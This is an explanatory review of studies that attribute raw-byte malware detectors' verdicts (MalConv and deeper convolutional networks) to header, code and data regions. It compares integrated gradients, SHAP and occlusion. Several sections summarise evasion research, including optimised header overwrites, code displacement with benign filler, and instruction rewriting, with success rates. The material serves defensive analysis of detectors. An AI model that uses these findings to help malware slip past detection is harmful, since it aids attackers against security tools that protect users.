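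In the abstract, the team makes the stronger claim that MalConv does not learn "any meaningful characteristic" from the data and text sections, and in the introduction they describe the network as almost ignoring them. In the results section, however, they report that .text has a large impact. These statements could be reconciled if the code influences the score through patterns that are not "meaningful" because they have nothing to do with malicious behaviour. But the attributions only measure how much each region influences the score, and the team did not examine which patterns in the code the network responded to.

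The results section is more reliable because it describes the measurement itself. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* had also found 13% to 15% of winning windows in the code sections, for a MalConv trained on other data. Still, the stronger version has spread to *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021), which reports that MalConv classifies files by their header bytes and ignores those in other sections.

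### Half of the attribution in the code

Perasso and colleagues set out to quantify this kind of dependence. They took 210 malware files from the test set of Speakeasy, a published malware collection, with 30 from each of seven families such as ransomware, keyloggers and trojans. The 210 benign files came from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation. They ran integrated gradients on a 1 MB MalConv and on Coull and Gardner's network, both trained on EMBER, with the empty file as the baseline.

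They measured three regions they considered irrelevant to whether a program is malicious: the DOS header, the slack and the overlay. For comparison, they also measured the code. Malware often renames or removes the .text section, so they counted the first section marked as executable as the code, whatever its name.

Their algorithm computes each region's squared norm, the sum of its squared attributions, and divides it by the squared norm of the whole file. It then averages this share over the files. The squared norms of separate regions add up to that of the whole file, so subtracting the measured shares from 1 gives the share of everything the team did not measure, shown in the last column of the table.

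| Network and files | DOS header | Slack | Code | Overlay | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, malware | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.33 |
| MalConv, benign | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Deeper network, malware | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Deeper network, benign | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.09 |

The remainder includes the PE header, along with data, resources, import tables and any further code sections, so Perasso and colleagues did not re-measure the region that ranked highest in 2019. Based on their results, the PE header's share in MalConv could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.33 in malware and 0.16 in benign files. These limits assume that the regions don't overlap. If the team counted the slack at the end of the code section as both slack and code, the remainder would be larger.

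The limits also depend on the norms being squared. The algorithm squares them, but the accompanying text refers only to the norm, which is the square root and does not add up in the same way. In a file whose ordinary norms matched MalConv's malware averages, the unmeasured bytes would have a share of √(1 − 0.51² − 0.09² − 0.07²), or about 0.85, well above the code's 0.51. The algorithm is the more precise description, so the smaller remainders are more likely to be right.

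A section's size also affects its share, as the team acknowledges, because larger sections contribute more to the total. In a 400,000-byte program whose code section makes up half the file, a share of 0.51 means that a typical code byte has about as much attribution as the file's average byte. The DOS header and stub together normally take up 128 bytes, or 0.03% of such a program. If their share is 0.07, their squared attribution per byte is about 220 times the file's average, so a typical byte there has about 15 times (the square root of 220) the attribution of a typical byte in the file. By this estimate, the 2025 numbers support the earlier observation that MalConv gives unusual weight to individual bytes in the DOS header, even though the region's share is small.

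Perasso and colleagues score each network by subtracting the attribution shares of the DOS header, slack and overlay from the code's share. They take a positive score to mean that the network relies mostly on the features that matter. MalConv scores 0.29 and the deeper network 0.25. The averages in the table would give the deeper network 0.23, and the paper does not explain this small discrepancy. More importantly, the score leaves out the PE header. A network with 0.50 of its attribution on code, 0.40 on the PE header and 0.10 on the DOS header would score 0.40, higher than either of these networks.

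### The same attributions can give very different shares

The two studies summarized their attributions differently, and the choice of summary can change which region appears to matter most. For example, a program might have 300 header bytes, each with an attribution of +0.002, and 90,000 code bytes, half with an attribution of +0.0002 and half with −0.0002. All other bytes have an attribution of zero.

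| Summary | Header | Code | Header's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0.6 | 0 | 100% |
| Sum of squares (squared norm) | 0.0012 | 0.0036 | 25% |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.6 | 18 | 3% |

The network and the file are the same in every row, and the attribution of a header byte is always ten times as large as that of a code byte. A reader would conclude from the signed sums alone that the network ignores the code, and from the absolute values alone that it ignores the header.

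The signed sum keeps the link to completeness. In this example, the score is 0.6 above the baseline, and the header accounts for the whole difference. But the sum hides the positive and negative attributions that cancel within the code, and it can be unstable when a large region nearly cancels out. If 51% of the code bytes were positive and 49% negative, instead of an even split, the code's total would be 0.36 and the header's share would fall from 100% to 62.5%.

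Absolute values prevent this cancellation, but the code in the example has 300 times as many bytes as the header, so even small attributions add up to a large total. Some of these attributions may be noise from the artificial points along the path.

Squaring gives large values more weight relative to small ones, since a byte with twice the attribution counts four times as much. The result therefore depends on how concentrated the evidence is. If the same 0.6 were spread over 3,000 header bytes at +0.0002 each, the header's share by squared norm would drop from 25% to 3%, although its effect on the score would not change.

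None of these three summaries is correct in general. The signed sum is suited to finding which region moved the score away from the baseline. Per-byte attributions are better for finding where a small edit might have a large effect, since a region's share is misleading for that purpose under all three summaries.

Demetrio and colleagues summed signed attributions and found that the COFF and optional headers dominated, while Perasso and colleagues squared the attributions and found that code had the largest share among the regions they measured. As the example shows, the same network could produce both results, so the later study does not refute the earlier one. It is evidence against the claim that MalConv ignores the code, because the code's attributions are too large for that. Perasso and colleagues did not publish signed totals by region, so it is unknown how much of the code's attributions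 cancels out. A plot of MalConv's average attributions in the 2025 paper shows contributions towards both classes, many of them in executable sections, with peaks elsewhere.

### How far the files can support the result

The 2019 region chart may describe a single program, which would show that header dominance occurs but not how common it is. The 2025 sample is larger and evenly divided between malware families, but it is still small, and Perasso and colleagues call their analysis preliminary. They report averages without any measure of variation between files, so a code share of 0.51 could mean that most programs are near one half, or that the code dominates in some and hardly matters in others.

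The comparison between classes is limited because the benign files all come from Microsoft's operating system, whereas the malware comes from many developers. The gap in slack, 0.26 against 0.09 for MalConv, may reflect how Microsoft builds its system files more than any difference between harmless and harmful programs. It could also reflect how much slack the files contain, which the paper does not report. Testing benign programs from other companies would help separate these explanations. Taking benign files from Windows folders also causes problems in training, but here it affects only the test, because both networks were trained on EMBER.

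Normalization adds to the uncertainty about the benign files. The algorithm divides each file's attributions by that file's total, so a file with tiny attributions counts as much as one with large ones. For a benign file that scores almost the same as the empty baseline, a slack share of 0.26 could represent very little attribution.

Truncation affects the two networks differently. The June 2025 preprint stated that most of the samples were longer than 1 MB, but the version published in December corrected this to 100 of the 420. MalConv therefore received 320 files in full. The deeper network accepts only 100 KB, so it received 137 in full. Bytes beyond the limit cannot affect the score, so they contribute nothing to any region's share. The headers are at the front of the file and almost always fit within the limit, but some of the code and data may not. The two networks' region shares therefore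 describe different portions of the same files, and their similar scores are weak evidence that they learned similar things.

Truncation also removes most overlays in long files, since the overlay comes last. But about three quarters of the files fit within the limit, so truncation cannot fully explain why the overlay's share is zero for MalConv. Perhaps few of those files had an overlay, but the paper does not report how many did. Without that number, the zero is weak evidence that MalConv does not use appended bytes.

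## Testing the attributions by changing parts of the file

Researchers can test an attribution by changing the part of the file it refers to and running the network again. When one team overwrote the regions of malware files one at a time, overwriting the optional header changed MalConv's verdict far more often than overwriting any other region. But a second team changed most verdicts by rewriting code, and MalConv's output barely changed when a third team blanked small blocks of the file.

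### Why blanking a region can change so little

Occlusion replaces a region with neutral content and measures how far the score falls:

effect of region R = F(x) − F(x with R blanked)

The method needs only the detector's output, so it also works on antivirus products whose workings are secret. Its results can differ sharply from those of gradient methods, even for a very simple network.

Suppose a file has a header signal of 3 and a code signal of 2, and the detector's score is the larger of the two. Integrated gradients attributes all 3 points to the header, because the header signal stays larger as both signals increase proportionally from zero. But blanking the header only lowers the score from 3 to 2, the value of the code signal. Blanking the code alone leaves the score at 3, and blanking both lowers it to 0.

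Shapley values instead average what each signal adds over the two possible orders. The header adds 3 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, for an average of 2. The code adds 2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, for an average of 1.

| Method | Header | Code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Occlusion, one region at a time | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 1 | 3 |

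All three results are valid. Integrated gradients credits the signal that set the score, occlusion measures how much the score drops when only that signal is removed, and Shapley values split the credit for overlapping evidence. If both signals were 3, blanking either one alone would not change the score, so occlusion alone would suggest that neither matters.

MalConv takes 128 such maxima, one per filter. When researchers blank the window that produced a filter's maximum, the window with the next-highest value replaces it, and the filter's output falls only by the difference between the two values. Programs also contain similar evidence in several places. For example, a compiler leaves traces in both the header fields and the code it generates. A region can therefore have a large attribution but a small occlusion effect.

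MalConv's filters may also overlap. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Malware Analysis*, a survey by Manthena, Shajarian and colleagues (2024), describes a 2020 study of EMBER's MalConv by Bose and colleagues. That team interpolated between correctly classified files instead of starting from an empty one, and mapped the correlations between pairs of filters. They found that the network weighted certain parts of the executable heavily, and that one filter specialized in malicious traits while another generalized across samples. The survey gives no figures by region, so it does not help to separate the header's influence from the code's.

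Occlusion is also difficult because the blanked region has to contain something. Zeros are common in real files, but mostly as filler. Random bytes look like compressed or encrypted content, and bytes copied from a harmless program add evidence of their own. Any new content may also produce the maximum value for some of the filters.

MalConv was also trained only on files with headers, so blanking the header may give its final layer a combination of filter outputs that it never learned to weigh. Part of any change in the score could then come from the altered file being unusual, not from the loss of the header.

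Training a new network without the region avoids this problem. For *Malware Makeover* (2019, revised 2021), Lucas, Sharif and colleagues trained their own MalConv without the headers. It still classified 98.5% of 27,832 test files correctly, and it detected 96.1% of the malware at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, so the rest of the file was enough to separate the classes in this collection. However, the team gathered the files over about two weeks and expected slightly lower accuracy on more varied data. A retrained network may also learn to use evidence that the original did not need, so the result does not show how much a MalConv with access to headers depends on them.

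### Blanking up to 2 KB

In *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) used occlusion to test whether a detector's verdict depended on one small part of a program. The detector was a MalConv trained on about 2 million files. Testing every block would have taken too long, so they used a binary search. They blanked each half of a file in turn, chose the half whose blanking lowered the detector's confidence more, and repeated the process on that half until the block was no longer than 2,048 bytes. A 1 MB file takes nine halvings.

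Fleshman's team then filled the chosen block with either random bytes or bytes from a benign training file. Neither replacement had much effect on MalConv's detection rate on about 40,000 malware files, although the same changes noticeably weakened some commercial antivirus products. The team inferred that MalConv uses features spread throughout the file.

This result is only weak evidence against header reliance, even though a block of 2,048 bytes could cover an entire typical header. The team searched for the blocks using a byte n-gram model, then tested them on MalConv. They did not report where in the files the blocks lay, so few may have touched the header. Searching by halves can also miss duplicated evidence, because blanking one copy leaves the other in place. The detection rate counts only verdicts, so a file whose score fell from 0.99 to 0.60 would still count as detected.

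As of late 2026, no published study appears to have blanked each named region of the file in turn and reported how far a raw-byte network's score fell. Recent work has focused on networks that classify malware converted to images. *The Road Less Traveled* (Brosolo, Vinod P and Conti, 2025) used occlusion maps on such networks, and *An analysis of different xAI methods for explaining malware image classifications* (de Jonge, 2026) compared methods for explaining them. Those networks detect two-dimensional patterns, so the findings do not apply to MalConv.

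### Overwriting one region at a time

In *Explainability Guided Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Malware Detectors* (2024), Aryal, Gupta and colleagues compared attributions with the effect of overwriting each region of a file. They trained their own MalConv and used DeepExplainer to compute SHAP values for 500 malware files. DeepExplainer approximates Shapley values by passing contributions back through the network, layer by layer, to the byte embeddings.

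DeepExplainer compares a file with a set of background files, and the team used 100 malware programs as the background. The attributions therefore explain why a program's score differs from that of typical malware, not from that of an empty or harmless file. The DOS header varies little between programs, so it mostly matches the background, which may be why its attributions are so small here.

The team then overwrote one region at a time, changing at most 4,096 bytes in each. They optimized the new bytes to lower MalConv's score, so the test measured how much someone who controls a region can influence the verdict. Occlusion would instead measure the effect of removing the region's content.

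The table shows the averages. The fourth column uses absolute SHAP values, and the last gives the evasion rate after 20 rounds of optimization. Another 20 rounds changed no rate by more than two percentage points.

| Region | Bytes changed | SHAP, signed | SHAP, unsigned | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOS header | 64 | −0.0035 | 0.025 | 9.2% |
| PE signature | 4 | 0 | 0.029 | 2.8% |
| COFF header | 20 | −0.0474 | 0.291 | 3.9% |
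| Optional header | 223 | −0.1636 | 1.598 | 75.1% |
| Data directories | 127 | 0.0903 | 0.495 | 19.5% |
| Section table | 127 | 0.0013 | 0.011 | 2.8% |
| .text | 3,822 | 0.0004 | 0.101 | 22.9% |
| .data | 3,550 | 0.0115 | 0.210 | 16.7% |
| .rdata | 3,172 | −0.0003 | 0.147 | 41.4% |
| .rsrc | 3,607 | 0.0023 | 0.070 | 30.3% |
| .reloc | 2,627 | 0.0010 | 0.105 | 37.4% |
| After the end of the file | 3,863 | −0.0002 | 0.040 | 7.1% |

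The optional header stands out on both measures. Its 223 bytes match the usual size of the whole optional header in a 32-bit program, including the data directories. Overwriting only the directories flipped 19.5% of verdicts, so most of the effect depends on the fields before them, such as the linker version and memory settings.

In a small program with a standard layout, the optional header and the DOS header both lie in MalConv's first 500-byte window, so the gap between 75% and 9% is unlikely to come from max-pooling selecting one and not the other. It probably comes from the number of bytes changed and the weight the filters give them.

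The edits to the optional header broke the programs, so the 75% is not the success rate of a practical attack. The edits to the PE signature, the COFF header, the data directories and the section table also broke them. Among the edits that kept programs working, those in .rdata had the highest evasion rate, at 41%, but they required changing more than 3,000 bytes. The 9% for the DOS header is far below the rate Demetrio and colleagues achieved in 2019 against EMBER's MalConv, a network trained on different files.

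The header's influence looks even greater when the evasion rate is divided by the number of bytes changed. Per 100 bytes, the rate is about 34 percentage points for the optional header, 1.3 for .rdata and 0.6 for .text. Aryal's team made a similar adjustment and concluded that edits to the headers are much more efficient. However, the adjustment is unreliable for tiny regions. The PE signature and the section table have the same evasion rate, 2.75%, although the signature edit changed 4 bytes and the section table edit changed 127. Both rates may come from files that MalConv misclassified before any edit. If so, the signature's 69 points per 100 bytes would not reflect any effect of the edit.

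The size of a region's SHAP value, ignoring its sign, predicted the evasion rate better than the signed value did. Across the twelve regions, the rank correlation with evasion rate was about 0.57 for the unsigned value and −0.08 for the signed value. The sign is less useful because it describes the bytes currently in the file, which the edit replaces. If a region already pushes the score towards benign, optimized bytes can push it further. With only twelve regions, 0.57 is a rough figure, and the COFF header is a clear exception. It has the third-largest unsigned value but an evasion rate of just 3.9%, perhaps because it is only 20 bytes long and leaves little room for changes.

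Regions that differ so much in size are hard to compare, so the team also tested blocks of equal size within the same section. They divided sections of more than 10,000 bytes into 4,096-byte blocks and overwrote either the first block, the block with the smallest unsigned SHAP value, or the block with the largest.

| Section | First block | Smallest SHAP | Largest SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| .text | 27.5% | 17.7% | 57.4% |
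| .data | 31.3% | 10.2% | 35.9% |
| .rdata | 38.8% | 12.2% | 49.0% |
| .rsrc | 23.1% | 18.8% | 38.0% |

This is better evidence that the attributions reflect what influences the detector, because the number of bytes is the same in every column. It also suggests that the first table understates the code's influence. The most important block in .text has an average unsigned SHAP value of 0.53, but the whole section averages only 0.10. Different files may explain part of the gap, but the more likely explanation is that positive and negative contributions cancel when the team adds them up across a section.

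The biggest doubt about the study concerns its training data. The introduction refers to a detector trained on malware and benign files, but the description of the experiment lists only 6,000 malware files, 5,000 of them for training. A network cannot learn to separate two classes from examples of one, so the team presumably also used benign files, but their number and origin are unknown. If most came from a single source, such as a Windows folder, the network could have used the optional header to tell where a file came from, and the header's large effect might be specific to this network.

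### Fitting a linear model to blanked copies

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Instance Attack*, combined occlusion with a local linear explanation, a simple model that imitates the network near one particular file. They cut the file into blocks, made many copies with different blocks set to zero, and recorded the network's score for each copy. They then fitted the function

g = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

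where mᵢ is 1 if block i is intact and 0 if it is blank. The weight wᵢ estimates how much block i contributes. Because the copies cover combinations of blocks, this method can detect duplicated evidence that blanking one block at a time would miss.

A linear function cannot reproduce a maximum, though. In the earlier example, the four possible versions of the file score 3, 3, 2 and 0. The best linear fit gives the header a weight of 2.33 and the code 1.33, which add up to 3.67, although the intact file scores 3.

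Sun's team applied the method to MalConv and to AvastNet, which has four convolutional and four dense layers and takes the first 512 KB of a file as input. With blocks of 4 to 8 KB, about 94% of the weights were below 0.1 in both networks, and no more than 0.5% were above 0.2. The weights clustered around zero, and some blocks pushed the prediction towards malware while others pushed it towards benign.

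The team also added up the weights of all the code blocks in each file. In half of the files, code accounted for about 50% of the weight, so they concluded that data sections matter too. The 2023 journal version, *Instance attack*, repeats this statement, but according to its caption for the same graph, about half of the code sections contribute little. Either way, the remaining weight includes the headers as well as the data, and the team did not report the headers' share separately for the two networks.

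The networks found some plausible clues in data outside the code. For example, a web address belonging to DigiCert, a company that issues security certificates, pushed MalConv towards classifying a file as benign. An import table that included IsDebuggerPresent, a function that malware often uses to detect analysts, pushed AvastNet towards classifying a file as malware.

However, the malware in the training set had no PE headers, because Microsoft had released it that way for a competition. The benign files came from a Windows 7 computer, and the team does not describe removing their headers, so a header alone could have marked a file as benign. The networks must have learned more than that, since MalConv still detected 68 of 88 new malware files with intact headers (77%). But its accuracy on the original test set was 96%. The shares of code and data in these networks may differ greatly from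 those in a MalConv trained on complete files.

The team also tried the method on EMBER's LightGBM model, which applies decision trees to features that a parser extracts from the file. For one malware program, the first 4,096 bytes had a weight of 0.93, and no other block's weight exceeded 0.03 in magnitude. The 2022 version concluded that the model relied on "false causalities" in the header. But the parser needs the header to find everything else, so blanking the header probably spoiled features from the whole file. The weight of 0.93 may therefore reflect the parser's dependence on the header more than the model's.

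### Rewriting the code

If MalConv's verdicts rested almost entirely on the header, changes to the code should rarely flip them. Lucas and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that code changes can flip verdicts. They rewrote machine instructions in malware without changing what the programs did, then tested the modified files on their own AvastNet and MalConv, both trained without headers, and on EMBER's MalConv, which is the most relevant here because it reads headers. For each network, they chose 100 unpacked malware files smaller than 512 KB that their own networks detected with high confidence.

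Random rewriting had almost no effect. The team made 200 variants of each file, and no more than four files evaded any of the networks. Fleshman and colleagues had found similar robustness to random edits outside the code. Only 20 of 1,000 malware files evaded their MalConv model after up to ten edits, such as renaming a section, changing the header checksum or appending bytes.

The results changed once Lucas's team chose the edits that lowered the score. They tested two kinds:

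- In-place edits exchange instructions for equivalent ones or reorder them, without changing the file's size. They evaded detection for at most 52% of the files, with some success against EMBER's MalConv.
- Displacement moves pieces of code to a new section and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect. It succeeded for at least 92% of the files on every network, even when the files could grow by only 1%.

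A file counted as a success if any of ten attempts evaded detection, so a single attempt worked less often than these figures suggest.

The results for EMBER's MalConv are hard to reconcile with the claim that it almost ignores code. However, displacement also changes the section table, because each new section needs an entry there. In-place edits leave the layout unchanged, so their lower success rate is a better measure of how much the model relies on code.

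The filler probably accounts for much of the difference between the two kinds of edit. In-place edits are limited to a few equivalent instructions, while displacement makes room for content designed to be classified as benign. In a 512 KB file, 1% is about 5,200 bytes, enough to fill ten of MalConv's windows. Lucas's team reports that its attempts failed until it had a large variety of do-nothing instructions to choose from, so moving the code alone was not enough.

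Sun and colleagues tested the filler more directly. They moved randomly chosen pieces of code and data and filled the gaps with random bytes, which caused MalConv to miss three malware files and AvastNet four. Filling the gaps with content the networks had weighted heavily raised the evasion rate to as much as 24% for MalConv and 39% for AvastNet. When they used the same kind of filler but also chose which pieces to move, the rate reached 59% for MalConv and 45% for AvastNet with only code moved, and 53% and 35% with only data moved.

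These numbers suggest that the filler's content matters a great deal, but they don't give exact shares. Measuring those would require moving the most influential code and filling the gaps with neutral bytes, and neither team reports such a test. The percentages from Sun's team also come from networks whose training malware had no headers.

Max-pooling explains why filler can work even if the original code stays in the file. If the new bytes produce the strongest response for a filter that pushes the score towards benign, they lower the malware score without removing any evidence of malware. An evasion through code edits therefore proves that MalConv responds to bytes in that region, but not that the malicious instructions caused the original detection.

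Two further experiments by Fleshman and colleagues are relevant to what MalConv learns from code. In the first, they packed their test files with UPX, which also rewrites the headers. MalConv still detected 92.2% of the malware, down from 97.2%, but it correctly classified only 68.1% of the benign files, down from 90.7%. The window counts in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* had not settled whether MalConv treats packing as a sign of malware. This network, at least, misclassified many more harmless programs as malware once they were packed. Fleshman's team suspected that the training data contained too few packed benign files.

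In the second experiment, they used a tool that inserts a malicious payload into harmless programs, largely by reusing the programs' existing instructions. MalConv flagged 17.6% of 13,560 programs before the insertion and 18.8% afterwards. The insertion left traces in the bytes, as an n-gram model they trained specifically to detect it was 97.6% accurate. MalConv had not learned to recognize these traces from its ordinary training data, so real malicious functionality changed its verdicts much less than optimized filler did in the other studies.

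## What a deeper network takes from headers

MalConv has a single convolutional layer, so its reliance on headers could result from its simple design. Coull and Gardner examined a network with five such layers and found that headers mattered there too, but many of the influential fields were ones a malware analyst would also check. They attributed the difference to the network's depth and the amount of training data, but they did not vary depth in their experiments, and later comparisons give the explanation only limited support.

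### Three training set-ups

Coull and Gardner trained the same design three times and tested each version on 16.55 million files collected between June and August 2018, half of them malware. The F1 score combines the fraction of flagged files that are malware with the fraction of malware that the network flags.

| Network | Training files | Collected | Malware | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
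| Small | 7.27 million | July to November 2016 | 50% | 0.943 | 0.98 |
| Baseline | 15.62 million | July 2015 to July 2017 | 20% | 0.919 | 0.96 |
| Baseline with dropout | 15.62 million | July 2015 to July 2017 | 20% | 0.869 | 0.87 |

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. It is a form of regularization, which discourages a network from fitting the peculiarities of its training data. More data and more regularization normally help a network on new files, but here the network trained on the fewest and oldest files did best.

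The training sets of the first two networks also differ in composition. The small set had the same proportion of malware as the test set, and neither had been resampled. For the baseline set, Coull and Gardner sampled from more than 100 million files so that no malware family dominated, and they limited malware to 20%. A network trained on a low proportion of malware tends to give lower scores and may miss more malware at a fixed threshold. This cannot fully explain the drop in performance, because the AUC also fell, and it does not depend on a threshold.

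The second and third networks are easier to compare because they differ only in dropout. Coull and Gardner considered whether the third network needed more training, since dropout can slow learning by a factor of two or three. They thought this less likely because the network's validation error had stopped falling.

### From single bytes to short patterns

The network's first step replaces each byte with ten learned numbers. Bytes with similar numbers are nearly interchangeable to the later layers, while a byte far from all the others has a distinct role. Coull and Gardner used a clustering algorithm to find these outliers among the 257 symbols and found 13 in the small network, 31 in the baseline and 158 with dropout.

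The outliers that the first two networks shared included the letters "e", "o" and "t", the byte that begins a common call instruction, and the values 0 to 3. Coull and Gardner interpreted the values 0 to 3 as codes for processor registers. But small numbers are also common in header fields and data, and the embedding gives a byte the same ten numbers wherever it occurs. The outliers therefore suggest that the networks respond to text and instructions, but do not show where in the file those bytes occurred.

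The first convolutional layer gives more specific evidence. Coull and Gardner disassembled the places in the ransomware files where its 96 filters responded most strongly, and found mainly two kinds of pattern:

- **Text, especially the names of imported functions.** One filter in the small network responded to names containing "C" and "r", such as CryptEncrypt, a Windows encryption function. With dropout, one filter responded only to the word "Directory".
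- **Short instruction sequences.** Some filters responded to a series of push instructions, which often pass values to a function, and others to a push followed by a call.

Call instructions and the names in the import table can both reveal which Windows functions a program uses. The network cannot connect the two, because it cannot follow the address in a call instruction to the matching name.

Coull and Gardner then recorded the 100 strongest first-layer activations in each of 4,000 files, half malware and half benign. In malware, the small network's activations were concentrated in the headers, at the start of the file. The baseline network's activations spread further into the file, and in the network with dropout, the headers no longer contained the majority. The distribution in benign files differed much less across the three networks. The small network, whose activations were most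 concentrated in malware headers, was also the most accurate.

The dropout network relied less on headers, but not necessarily more on code. Its most prevalent filter responded only to the filler between sections, repeated bytes with the value 255. Coull and Gardner suggest that regularization replaced features specific to malware with more general ones that occur in both malware and benign files. This could explain the lower accuracy, since a feature that is equally common in both classes does not help to separate them.

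They also report that the filters in the first two networks had five times as many malware activations as those in the dropout network. This is hard to interpret because, with 2,000 files per class and 100 activations per file, each class should have 200,000 activations in every network. The count must follow some other rule that the paper does not state.

### Attributing the final score

A strong response in the first layer may have little effect on the verdict, because four more convolutional layers follow. To attribute the final score to individual bytes, Coull and Gardner used GradientSHAP, a close relative of integrated gradients. Integrated gradients follows a path from one fixed baseline. GradientSHAP instead picks a random file from a background collection and a random point on the straight line between that file and the one under study, then calculates the gradient there. It repeats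 this many times and averages the results:

aᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ

where b is the background file and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The underlying method, expected gradients, comes from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), which proposed it partly to avoid having to choose a single baseline.

Completeness still holds, but the reference is now an average score, as *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) explains:

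Σᵢ aᵢ(x) = F(x) − average of F(b)

Coull and Gardner used their 4,000 files, half of them malware, as the background and drew 1,000 samples. An accurate network's average score on the background files should be near 0.5. If a ransomware file scored 0.98, its attributions would add up to about 0.48. These attributions are relative to a typical mix of programs instead of an empty file.

When references are drawn from the same distribution as the training data, header bytes that never vary, such as the opening "MZ", receive no attribution. According to *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), such references also avoid the problem of an unrealistic baseline. However, the points interpolated between two programs are still not real programs.

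The method compares files position by position, which works better for some parts of a file than others. The PE header starts at different offsets in different programs, so one program's checksum may line up with a different field in another. Further into the file, the method compares a program's bytes with whatever bytes are at the same positions in unrelated programs.

Coull and Gardner added up each byte's ten attributions and merged neighbouring bytes with the same sign into segments. A segment's total depends partly on its length, so a long stretch of weak evidence can outrank a decisive four-byte field.

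They applied the method to six files from the WannaCry, NotPetya and BadRabbit ransomware families, and published plots only for the WannaCry worm. The small network's evidence was spread throughout the input and included many spurious contributions towards a benign verdict, while the dropout network's evidence was concentrated in a few segments. The first layer showed the reverse, with the small network's activations concentrated on the headers and the dropout network's spread more widely. The first-layer shift away from the headers therefore does not show that the final verdict came to depend on more of the file.

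The dates of the training sets may also explain the narrow evidence. WannaCry spread in May 2017, after the small training set ended but before the baseline set did. The baseline and dropout networks may have trained on copies of WannaCry and learned a few bytes that identify it, while the small network had to rely on WannaCry's resemblance to older malware.

### What the header fields tell an analyst

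Most of the features that Coull and Gardner labelled in the WannaCry plots are header entries. None is malicious in itself, but each reveals something about how the program was built or distributed.

**A checksum of zero.** The optional header has a four-byte field for a checksum, a number calculated from the file's contents. Microsoft requires a checksum only for kernel-mode drivers and some system libraries, and its linker calculates one only if the developer selects that option. A zero usually means that no checksum was calculated, which is common in ordinary software too. Coull and Gardner nevertheless describe a zero as a useful clue because a large fraction of malware has an incorrect checksum. In the small and baseline networks, the zero pushed the score towards malware. In the network with dropout, the related feature responded to a non-zero value and pushed the score towards benign,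 which reflects the same correlation.

One data directory in the optional header gives the location of the file's digital signature. If the entry is empty, the program is unsigned, so an analyst cannot use a certificate to establish who published it. The signature itself is usually at the end of the file, so if the program is longer than the network's 100 KB limit, the header entry may be the only trace of the signature that the network receives. The network can detect the entry but cannot check whether the signature is valid.

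The slides for Coull and Gardner's talk also mention a missing exception directory. In 64-bit Windows programs, this directory points to a table for handling errors, but 32-bit programs for ordinary PC processors normally leave it empty. Its absence may therefore indicate only that the program is 32-bit.

**A well-formed timestamp.** The COFF header normally records when the linker produced the file. A plausible date suggests that a standard tool filled in the field and nobody erased it, but it proves little because anyone can write one. A date in the future or in 1970 suggests tampering or an unusual tool. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) discarded implausible timestamps and had to use the rest to sort malware by age, because the malware-scanning service VirusTotal had only a third of their files and gave a "first seen" date for 7% of those.

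Many programs contain a **Rich header**, an additional block between the DOS stub and the PE header. According to *Rich Headers* (Poslušný and Kálnai, 2020), Microsoft's linker has added it to every native program since Visual Studio 97 SP3, with no way to opt out. The header records which build tools the developer used, their build numbers and how often each was used. Analysts can decode these details to help sort new files, as *Finding the Needle* demonstrated on 964,816 malware samples.

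The network probably cannot decode the contents of the Rich header, because the linker scrambles them with a key that varies between files, making the bytes look almost random. Coull and Gardner were therefore puzzled that some of the strongest evidence for benign came from this area. They hypothesize that the network detects the fixed text next to the scrambled bytes, such as the word "Rich", and so identifies programs built with Microsoft's linker. A considerable fraction of malware is built with other tools, such as Delphi, so the header would be evidence that a file is benign.

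This clue was misleading for WannaCry, which is malware but has a Rich header. Coull and Gardner did not test the hypothesis by removing the block or the text beside it. Mohammed and Zhang (2026) also point out in *Beyond the Wrapper* that packers may rewrite or delete the Rich header. SANS Internet Storm Center warns analysts never to trust header metadata without further checks, because it can be altered.

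The slides also label the names of the .text and .rdata sections, and a .data section more than ten times as large in memory as on disk. A program may reserve this extra memory to unpack hidden content, or simply because it needs large empty buffers.

Some of the evidence came from outside the headers. It included the names of imported functions that open web addresses and install services, both relevant to a worm, and the import and export tables of a second program embedded in the first. Import names mattered at every level of the analysis.

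Instruction sequences, by contrast, appeared in the first layer but not among the final features. The later layers may have given them little weight, since harmless programs also push values and call functions. But Coull and Gardner labelled only the largest segments, so they could have missed many small contributions from code. Perasso and colleagues measured the whole code section instead, and found that it held about half of the squared attribution for the same architecture trained on EMBER.

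### Does depth explain the contrast with MalConv?

Coull and Gardner wrote that their results stood "in stark contrast" to those of Demetrio and colleagues, who had found mostly meaningless header features in MalConv. They argued that a network with enough layers and training data learns features throughout its input that resemble those an expert would choose. In the slides, they wrote more cautiously that the results "partly" contradict the MalConv findings.

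A plausible mechanism is that the deeper network can combine the end of the Rich header with the start of the PE header, or several directory entries with a section name, even if the distance between them varies slightly from file to file. In MalConv, each filter responds to a single 500-byte window, and nothing combines the windows before the final layer.

However, part of the contrast may come from the methods. Demetrio and colleagues used an empty file as the baseline, so DOS header bytes that never vary could receive attribution in MalConv but not in the deeper network. This would make the deeper network look more sensible even if both networks treated those bytes alike. The 2019 MalConv study also found that the COFF and optional headers, which contain the timestamp, checksum and signature directory, had the most influence. It summed attributions by region, not by individual field, so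 MalConv may have been using some of the same clues.

Coull and Gardner's experiments also did not isolate the effect of network depth or training-set size. Their three networks all had the same depth, and their two training sets differed in age, class balance and sampling as well as size. Coull and Gardner left the effect of architecture to future work.

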